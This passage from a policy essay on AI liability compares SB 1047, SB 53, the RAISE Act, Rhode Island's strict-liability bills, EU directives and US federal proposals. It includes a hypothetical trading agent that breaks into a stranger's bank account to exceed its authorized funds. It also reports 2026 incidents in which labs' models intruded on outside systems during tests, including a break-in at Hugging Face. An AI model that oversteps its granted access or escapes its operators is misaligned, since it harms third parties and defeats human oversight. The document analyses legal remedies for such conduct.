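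Most of the bill was therefore regulation. It required developers to take precautions before training and before release, whether or not harm followed, and provided for a state board to oversee the rules. This was closer to what van der Merwe and colleagues preferred than to Weil's plan. Anthropic's July letter was closer to Weil's plan than the bill was, but it kept the negligence standard.

### Support and opposition

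The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. In August the Assembly passed the final text by 48 to 16 and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9, according to LegiPlex. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

The industry was already fighting the bill in April. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a small model could be riskier than a large one and that any size threshold would be out of date within a year. It wanted California to wait for federal standards. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, called the feared disasters "speculative fiction" and objected that developers would have to guard against harm caused by third parties who used their models. The committee's staff replied that the industry's own leaders had publicly warned of such disasters.

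By late summer, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they worried it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill.

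Meta and several investors were more worried about liability. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, since they would be held responsible for what other people did with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the thresholds were arbitrary and would burden startups. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose startup the firm had backed, made the fullest argument about liability in *Fortune* in August. She wrote that the bill would hold the original developer responsible when someone else misused a model, even though no developer can predict every use. She said this would make beginners and small companies defensive.

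Li's argument has more force for open models than for startups. A company that spent less than $100 million on training would not have been covered, and one that adapted an existing model would have had no duties unless it spent more than $10 million on computing power. A large company releasing an open model would have carried a risk it couldn't control after release, but it would have been liable only for failing to take reasonable care, not for every misuse it had failed to predict. Startups that rely on free models from larger companies could still have suffered if those companies had stopped publishing them.

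Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it passed in its current form. They thought the science of testing models was too immature to support the bill's requirements, and they feared it would harm open-source development. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

In a second letter, sent to Newsom on the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Anthropic (2024) judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It liked the requirement that developers publish a safety plan and be honest about it, and thought that linking a developer's liability to the quality of its plan would encourage companies to write plans that worked. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and it found the rules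 for auditors ambiguous.

Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, wrote on August 26 that it was a "tough call" but California should probably pass the bill. He said he had long favored regulating AI like any other technology that might endanger the public. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had supported the bill since the spring, and Hinton said legislation "with real teeth" was needed to address the risks.

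### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29 (Newsom, 2024), Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

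The reasons Newsom gave the legislature for his veto were about regulation, not liability. His message never mentions damages, penalties or the attorney general, and it calls for "severe consequences for bad actors". He also rejected the view that California should wait for a catastrophe before acting or leave the subject to Washington. Fear of liability may still have played some part, since earlier that month he had told a conference in San Francisco that he was worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers.

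Newsom's objection to the threshold was partly right. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations that brought a model under the bill, but the $100 million minimum was fixed in the statute and would only have risen with inflation. A cheap model that could help someone make a pathogen would never have been covered. A liability rule doesn't need such a threshold, because it can apply to any model that causes enough harm. Newsom's main criticism is therefore not a reason to reject Weil's or Trout's proposals, though Trout's insurance requirement would need some way to identify the developers who must buy it.

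Wiener replied that the veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). He said the veto meant that companies building extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he would work with Li and other experts on a new approach. They joined the Joint California Policy Working Group, which Weil and Arnold later urged to pay more attention to liability. The group's report led to Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

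SB 53 kept the published safety plan, whistleblower protections, reports to the state about serious incidents, and the plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which even some opponents of SB 1047 had liked. It dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, the attorney general's power to seek damages under the act, and the clauses on contracts and corporate structure. Legislators also removed a planned requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, to satisfy opponents, and they raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

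The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been about $10 million for the smallest covered model that a developer trained from scratch, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power. But under SB 53 the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own safety plan even if no harm results, whereas the final text of SB 1047 would have imposed no civil penalty in that case.

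Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. But disclosure was only part of what the company had called essential in August 2024, when it warned Newsom that a law requiring only transparency might let companies adopt very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, and suggested liability for catastrophes or the regulation of insurance. SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their plans but does little about weak plans, which California still leaves to ordinary negligence suits.

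New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, it was tougher than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It gave private individuals no right to sue.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended act keeps the published safety plan, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It drops the ban on deploying dangerous models. It also lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same amounts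 that Illinois adopted in 2026.

Neither state's law would give a developer much reason to buy the $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example. A developer that left it out would risk a first penalty of at most $1 million, and probably only if its published plan had promised to install it.

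## Rhode Island's strict liability bills and Europe's withdrawn directive

SB 1047 would have left people injured by an AI model with the negligence suit they already had. In January 2025 Representative Lauren Carson introduced a bill in Rhode Island, H 5224, that would have given some of them a stronger claim by making the developers of the largest models strictly liable for certain harm to strangers. Senator Victoria Gu introduced a companion bill, S 358, in February. Weil supported the legislation, which included the strict liability he had called for but not the rest of his plan.

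### What H 5224 required

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) takes its size thresholds from SB 1047, so it covers only the largest models, along with copies and some adaptations of them. The developer of such a model would have to pay for an injury, however careful it had been, if four conditions held:

- The injured person was not a user of the model.
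- The injury would count as actual harm in an ordinary negligence case.
- The model caused the injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it.
- Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The bill excluded defamation. It also had a gap that looks like a drafting error. A company that spent more than $10 million adapting a covered model could become a developer itself, and the original developer was responsible for copies that others had adapted for $1 million or less. Neither rule seems to cover an adaptation that cost $5 million.

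In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill 5224*, Weil (2025) told the House Judiciary Committee that victims should have someone to sue when an AI system does something that would make a person liable. Victims can already sue a user who was at fault, but if the user was innocent, they have to prove that the developer was negligent. Weil did not expect product liability to help much. Its strictest rule covers manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle, and rarely fits software because copies of a program hardly ever differ from the original.

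He defended the limit to non-users on the ground that they, unlike customers, never agreed to the risk.

### An agent that empties a stranger's account

Suppose a teacher gives $5,000 to an AI agent that runs on a frontier model and tells it to trade only with that money. To trade with more, the agent guesses the password to a stranger's bank account, takes $40,000 and loses it all. The stranger notices too late for his bank to refund him. The teacher was not careless and doesn't have $40,000. To recover his money from the model's developer under existing law, the stranger would probably have to show that the developer had failed to take some reasonable precaution.

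He would have an easier case under H 5224. The model is almost certainly large enough for the bill to cover, and he has never used it. A person who broke into the account and took the money would have committed theft, and the teacher had no reason to expect any of this.

The developer's best argument would be that the bill doesn't cover the stranger's loss. The bill covers only injuries that meet the "actual harm element" of a negligence claim, and negligence law often denies compensation to people who lose only money. The stranger's lawyer would reply that the phrase requires only a real loss, and that taking a man's savings is different from costing a shop some sales by blocking the road outside. The stranger would probably win, but the drafters could have settled the point in a few words.

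Theft also requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else, and lawyers could dispute whether software intends anything. H 5224 avoids most of that dispute. If a person who did the same things in similar circumstances would have had the required state of mind, the jury presumes that the AI system had it too. The developer can rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems are incapable of having mental states. It could, for example, use logs to show that the agent mistook the account for one the teacher owned. A person who made that mistake would not be a thief, though guessing the password might still have been careless.

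When the same presumption reappeared in the 2026 bill, Gilrein (2026), writing for TechNet, called it an "unworkable legal fiction" because AI systems produce outputs from statistical patterns and have no purposes. But courts already decide what a corporation knew or intended, though it has no mind apart from its staff. The bill's test is what a person who did the same things would have intended, and juries already infer intent from actions in theft trials.

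The developer would also have two defenses. It could show that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a person. Neither would help in this case, because a careful investment adviser does not break into bank accounts. They would protect the developer of a hospital's X-ray system that missed a tumor a competent radiologist would also have missed. Both defenses mostly repeat the third condition, so they changed little in the 2025 bill.

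The fourth condition is a bigger weakness. Every report of an agent doing something forbidden makes it easier to argue that the next user could have anticipated such behavior. After the incidents of 2026, a developer's lawyer could argue that anyone who lets an agent handle money should expect trouble. Strict liability would then disappear as the danger became better known.

The condition would also have produced an odd result when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. If OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated that a model in a hacking test might break out, Hugging Face could not have relied on strict liability and would have had to sue for negligence. The same fact would have made negligence easier to prove.

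### What the bill would have done about a catastrophe

H 5224 did not cover misuse. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, the victims could have relied only on existing law, because the user intended the harm. Weil told the committee that the bill did nothing to increase developers' liability in such cases. Gu, one of its sponsors, said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) that the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms".

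The bill would have applied if a model escaped its operators and caused a blackout on its own, because a person who did that would have committed a crime. But it might not have covered a disaster made up of ordinary actions. For example, 100,000 trading agents could sell the same shares within a minute and cause a crash that ruins people who have never used an AI system. If a careful broker might have made any one of those sales, no agent would have committed a tort.

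Neither the 2025 bill nor the 2026 bill mentions punitive damages or insurance. After a near miss that caused $50 million in harm, a developer would owe $50 million and nothing for any larger disaster it had risked, so it would still not buy the $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example.

The bill would have worked better for accidents whose damages a developer could pay, such as the $5 billion blackout in an earlier example, provided the model caused the blackout by itself.

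### The broader bill of 2026

Carson introduced a new bill, H 8052, in February 2026. The bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the size threshold and the limit to non-users. It defines a developer as anyone who trains an AI system or fine-tunes an existing model. The family of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot could have sued under this bill if a person who said the same things to him would have committed a tort.

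H 8052 also improved the fourth condition by making the user's behavior matter only if the user had intended the harm or caused it through negligence. A victim would no longer lose his claim because the user had read about rogue agents, as long as the user took sensible precautions.

Users, however, agree to terms of service that often require them to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. H 8052 did not address this, but the Future of Life Institute's model bill bars forced arbitration and liability waivers. It also allows class actions and gives victims six years to sue after they discover an injury. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), the bill's full text, treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, so it would do by statute what Weil has asked judges to do.

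Rhode Island's 2025 bill covered only the largest models, but HB 8052 had no size threshold, so it reached companies it wasn't intended to cover. PRA Group, which buys and collects unpaid consumer debts, would have counted as a developer if it had fine-tuned a small model to write letters. In its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (Wayland, 2026), the company agreed that AI developers should answer for harm but asked legislators to limit the bill to high-risk uses such as frontier models.

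The 2026 defenses protected developers far more, because they became "absolute" and also covered claims under common law and existing statutes. Suppose an AI system reads X-rays for a hospital and misses one cancer in ten, as competent radiologists do. For a year, its developer has had an update that would reduce this to one in twenty but has not installed it. Today, a patient whose cancer the system missed could sue the developer for negligence. Under H 8052, the developer could end the case by showing that the system did as well as a human doctor. The bill was meant to increase developers' liability, but in this case it would have eliminated it, along with a reason to make AI safer than people.

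It was also unclear who could use those defenses, because they applied to a "covered model", a term left over from 2025 that the new bill never defined. A judge might have decided that the defenses protected every AI system or none.

### What happened to the Rhode Island bills

On February 11, 2025, the House Judiciary Committee considered H 5224 and recommended holding it for further study (FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025)). The Senate committee did the same with S 358 on March 18 (FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025)). Rhode Island committees routinely do this after a first hearing, and many bills go no further, as happened with these two.

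H 8052 had a hearing in March 2026. Rose (2026), a member of a local privacy group, supported it and argued that a new industry needs more accountability in court. The business groups opposed it. The Rhode Island Business Coalition still described the bill as covering harm to non-users, so it may have been working from the previous year's text.

No senator sponsored a companion bill in 2026, and H 8052 failed. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Governor Dan McKee signed three narrower AI measures. They require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, bar AI from practicing therapy, and require doctors to tell patients when AI is recording a visit. These measures set rules for companies or clinicians in familiar situations, whereas H 8052 would have required a jury to decide what an AI system's behavior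 would amount to if a person had done the same thing.

### Similar bills in other states

The closest match was New York's A 8833, introduced in June 2025, which would make developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to non-users. The bill was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

Other states considered negligence rules that gave careful developers some protection. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026) would require claimants to prove a lack of reasonable care. It would also presume that a product was not defective if its developer had followed the industry's best practices for testing, reduced foreseeable risks and disclosed them, though the claimant could rebut that presumption. A Maryland bill, HB 712, offered a similar defense, according to LegiPlex's *Maryland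 House Bill HB712* (2026).

One part of the Vermont bill bears on Weil's dispute with Ramakrishnan about whether a jury could fault a release. A claimant must show that a safer design was feasible, and "design" includes how the developer trained the model and made it available. A jury could therefore ask whether the company should have offered the model only through its own servers or removed some of the training data, but it could not fault the company for releasing the model at all. The bill had not moved since its referral to a committee on January 28, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026).

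### Strict liability for chatbots

Chatbot bills have made more progress, partly because several groups published a model bill that legislators could copy. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, January 2026) would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury the chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. It would also declare chatbots to be products, which would settle a question that has divided courts.

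Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced much the same rule in Illinois in February. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) would limit users' remedies to actual damages, an injunction and legal costs. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 27 (Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026)), and the industry association NetChoice (2026) was still testifying against it in May.

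New Jersey's A5607 got further. Members introduced it on October 5, 2026, and the Assembly's public safety committee approved it 5–1 two weeks later, with one abstention. In mid-November it was waiting for the Appropriations Committee. The bill covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion apps, and it applies to businesses that distribute chatbots as well as those that build them (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Companies would also pay $5,000 for each violation of its specific rules, such as the limits on using chat logs for advertising. EPIC, a privacy group that helped write the model bill, testified for A5607.

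On the day A5607 advanced, a New Jersey committee also discussed three AI bills by Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy but did not vote on them. One would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harms, unless they had made reasonable efforts. Seewald (2026) reports in *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* that Macurdy cited the break-in at Hugging Face and said companies would "take stronger measures" if civil liability affected their profits. Economists make the same argument for liability, but the bill's fine would be the same whether the harm was small or enormous.

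| | Rhode Island H 5224 (2025) | Rhode Island H 8052 (2026) | New Jersey A5607 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The largest models | Any AI system | Chatbots |
| Who gains a claim | Non-users | Anyone injured | Users |
| An agent steals $40,000 from a stranger | Developer probably liable | Developer liable | No new claim |
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | No new claim | Developer liable if a person would be | Provider liable |
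| A terrorist uses a model to kill thousands | No new claim | No new claim | No new claim |
| Progress | Held for study | Failed | Approved by one committee |

New Jersey's bill protects users, whom Rhode Island's first bill left out. It fits the lawsuits now in the courts, where the victims were mostly talking to the chatbot themselves. In a catastrophe, most victims would be people who had not used the system that hurt them.

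The chatbot measures that have become law mainly impose specific duties. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind children that they are talking to a machine (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). New York legislators passed restrictions on chatbots for minors in June 2026 and sent them to Governor Hochul (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026).

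A Michigan bill would allow punitive damages when certain chatbots harm children, and would let the attorney general seek a penalty even if no child has been hurt, according to *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*. This penalty resembles a charge for risk before harm occurs, though the risk is much smaller than those Weil has in mind.

### Europe's proposal to ease the burden of proof

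European lawmakers discussed strict liability for AI years before Rhode Island's did. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. The Parliament's draft capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million per incident, so if one failure killed 100 people, each family would have received €20,000. Trout's proposal also combines strict liability, insurance and a cap, but its cap would be about 100,000 times higher.

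The Commission chose a milder approach. Its proposed AI Liability Directive, published on September 28, 2022, left each country's negligence rules in place and made it easier for victims to prove their case. (A directive sets requirements that each EU country must then write into its own law.)

Suppose an AI system that controls a city's water treatment adds too much chlorine, and a resident falls ill. He suspects that the developer broke the EU's AI Act by using poor training data, but the developer has all the records. Under the proposal, he could ask the developer for them. If it refused, and his claim was plausible, a court could order it to hand over the relevant evidence. If the developer disobeyed, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care.

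He would still have to connect the poor data to the chlorine, which might be impossible even with the records. The proposal let the court presume this connection once he had shown that the company was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have affected what the system did, and that the system's action had made him ill. The company could try to rebut the presumption. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would apply only if the court thought the connection excessively difficult to prove.

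Making causation easier to prove can change how much care a developer takes before an accident. In the earlier example, $3 million of testing cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 4% to 2%. Suppose a court would treat skipping the tests as negligence, but victims could prove causation only three times in ten. A developer that skipped the tests would expect to pay $2.4 million in damages, less than the tests cost, so it would skip them. If the presumption let victims prove causation nine times in ten, the developer would expect to pay $7.2 million and would run the tests.

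The European Commission's proposed directive would not have helped people hurt by a developer that had taken reasonable care. The Commission promised to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance in a review five years after the directive took effect.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

Work on the proposal slowed while EU institutions finished the AI Act, which they adopted in 2024. By then, industry groups and some lawmakers argued that the Act and a new law on defective products had made the liability directive unnecessary. On February 11, 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work program, citing "no foreseeable agreement," and said it would consider whether to propose something else.

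The Commission announced the withdrawal on the day that Vice President JD Vance criticized European technology rules at an AI summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the Commission was yielding to American pressure and said it wanted to make Europe more competitive. Axel Voss, the German member who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, condemned the decision and said it would benefit large technology companies. The official reason is believable, since the proposal had made little progress in over two years. But the Commission was also trying to simplify its digital rules and attract AI investment, so competitiveness probably influenced the timing.

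### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU did adopt a form of strict liability that covers AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive of October 2024 replaces rules from 1985, and member countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

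Victims do not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. They can also order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules give victims of defective products much of the help with proof that the withdrawn proposal would have given them.

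The directive also goes further than H 5224 on misuse. A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because someone else contributed to the harm. If a court decided that a model's weak safeguards against bioweapons made it defective, the developer would owe full compensation to people injured in an attack, even though a terrorist carried it out. The directive dropped the old option for countries to cap a producer's total liability for a series of identical defective products.

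It would do less in a large blackout. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property and data used only for work. A family could claim for a relative who died when a ventilator stopped, but a factory could not claim for ruined machinery or lost production, which might be most of the cost. The stranger who lost $40,000 would also have no claim, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. Countries may still allow such claims under ordinary negligence law.

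Two of its exemptions matter especially for frontier AI. A company is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, so a model that escaped during internal testing would probably fall outside the directive. A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A developer could use this defense if its model had a hidden tendency that no existing test would reveal, the situation Weil most wants strict liability to cover. Countries can remove the defense for particular kinds of product, under certain conditions.

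The directive doesn't require developers to carry insurance and doesn't provide for punitive damages, so it gives them little reason to reduce the risk of damage exceeding their assets. Countries may create funds to compensate victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without using public money. A government could use this clause to make AI developers share the cost of one another's disasters, as American reactor owners do, but the directive doesn't require it to.

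## Liability in Congress from 2023 to 2026

On May 16, 2023, less than eight months after the European Commission proposed easing the burden of proof, Sam Altman asked a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a federal agency to license the most capable AI models. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had little faith in agencies. He asked Altman why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue OpenAI, and suggested a federal private right of action for anyone harmed by, for example, false medical advice. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue.

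People harmed by AI could sue the developer under state law if they could prove that it had been careless. Senator Josh Hawley wanted a federal statute that would guarantee them the right to sue, but Congress had not passed one by December 2026.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

That September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, published a one-page framework that combined Altman's idea with Hawley's. An independent body would license developers of advanced models, and both that body and injured people could sue the companies. The framework also called on Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not protect AI companies. The two senators had already introduced a bill to do that, but when Hawley asked the Senate in December 2023 to pass it without a formal vote, Ted Cruz objected.

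The framework listed harms such as breaches of privacy and violations of civil rights but did not specify whether a careful company would have to pay for them, so it set neither a negligence rule nor a strict liability rule. In 2025 the same senators proposed a federal tort for misuse of personal data, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. That bill addressed how companies obtain their training data and would not have helped someone who lost power because of a rogue model.

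### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley returned to physical and financial harm in September 2025, with Dick Durbin of Illinois, a senior Democrat. Parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child, he said in the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would apply to any AI system, however small, and would give a claimant four ways to win against its developer:

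- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
- The system did not do what the developer had expressly promised.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, and someone used or misused it in a way the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

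The first two routes are negligence rules. The fourth is strict liability, since the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". But the claimant would still have to prove a defect, and the bill does not define one for this purpose. For careless design, the claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The fourth route would come close to negligence if judges applied the same test to it, but it would be much stricter if they asked only whether the system was as safe as people expect.

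Even on the weaker reading, the bill would be a considerable improvement for many victims. The stranger who lost $40,000 to someone else's trading agent would have a claim, because the bill counts financial injury as harm. A jury could also infer a defect if his accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, a rule that resembles the malfunction doctrine Ramakrishnan recommends. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had designed the behavior, because the bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". Individuals, classes, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could all sue.

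Under one clause, if the developer were insolvent, the company that deployed the system could owe whatever the developer would have owed. If a developer with $5 billion sold a utility a control system that caused an $8 billion blackout, the victims could collect the remaining $3 billion from the utility. This would not directly make the developer more careful, but utilities might refuse to buy from developers that could not pay for the damage they caused. Trout's exclusive liability would remove that pressure on developers.

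The bill fits the accidents of 2026 less well. Its strict liability rule applies to a system that was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and its test for careless design refers to the same time. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would probably still have needed state negligence law, which the bill leaves in place except where the two conflict.

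The AI LEAD Act would not require insurance, and it would let the US attorney general seek civil penalties but does not set their amount. It would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, whenever the harm occurred, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Covering past harms would help families whose children have already died, but it could not deter decisions that companies have already made.

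The bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. *Reason* still attacked it as hostile to business, and it did not come to a vote.

### Which state laws Congress would override

In early 2026 the main dispute in Congress was whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 the previous July to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but some members still wanted a single set of national rules.

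Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to combine a single national rulebook with liability in her draft Trump America AI Act. It would impose a negligence standard, under which developers and deployers have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI regulation but let states adopt stronger protections than its own. Lawyers doubted that this would produce one rulebook (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).

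On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

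Under that wording, most state tort law would survive. Negligence law does not specifically regulate AI development, since it also applies to dog owners and truck drivers, so a family could still sue a developer for skipping a safety test. A state law like SB 1047, which would have required precautions before training, would almost certainly not survive.

Rhode Island's strict liability bills would be a harder case. Supporters would point out that a developer owes nothing until its model hurts someone, usually while the model is in use. Developers would reply that a rule that applies only to them, and is triggered by what their training produced, in effect regulates development. A judge could accept either argument. A clause stating that the act does not affect liability for injuries would remove the doubt.

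The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan was clearer about the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as turning their rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into federal rules, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Companies that broke them would face injunctions and civil penalties of up to $1 million a day.

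That penalty is much higher than those the three states impose. It would still take 1,000 days of violations, or nearly three years, to equal the cost of the $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example. A developer would also be in violation only if its own plan or a federal rule required the safeguard. But a penalty that grows every day gives a company a reason to end a violation, unlike a single $1 million fine.

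The sponsors argued that the risks of AI cross state lines, since companies build systems in one state and sell them in all fifty (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. When an interviewer pressed Trahan on preemption, she stressed that her negotiations with Obernolte had not started with it and that the text was only a draft (Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Many observers expected the draft to go no further because some in the industry and in Congress opposed it (ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*).

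### What changed in the summer of 2026

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had intruded on other organizations' computer systems during tests. By the end of September the known targets included several US agencies and the Australian government.

The first bills in response were about control and security. A July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Later that month, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

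The incidents also changed the argument about liability. Until then, members of Congress who wanted to hold developers liable could cite only chatbot deaths, which seemed to call for ordinary product liability, or disasters that had not happened. Now companies had admitted that their own systems had done things for which prosecutors would charge a person. This raised the question of whether prosecutors could charge the company, which led lawmakers to the federal hacking law.

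### Why the hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without permission and obtain information from it. Another provision covers deliberately sending code to cause damage, and a third covers intentionally breaking in and then recklessly causing damage. Victims can also sue for their losses.

All these offenses depend on what a person intended. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. If an employee had done it for the company, a court could treat the employee's intention as the company's, but no court has decided whether software has an intention that can be treated as its developer's. Alston & Bird (2026) noted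 that the act is plainly a crime when a person does it knowingly, but much harder to classify when an agent does it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's incidents would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think the existing statute might apply to the companies anyway. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to its provision on reckless damage. They argue that a company that turned off a model's safeguards, asked it to find security flaws and left it a route to the internet may have recklessly ignored a known risk. They cite a 1991 appeals court decision upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers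 and done damage without further instructions. They also cite a 2021 ruling that let a car owner sue Porsche over an update that accidentally damaged his car's system.

But under the provision, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars, even if they did not want the harm. OpenAI could say that it intended neither the access nor the harm.

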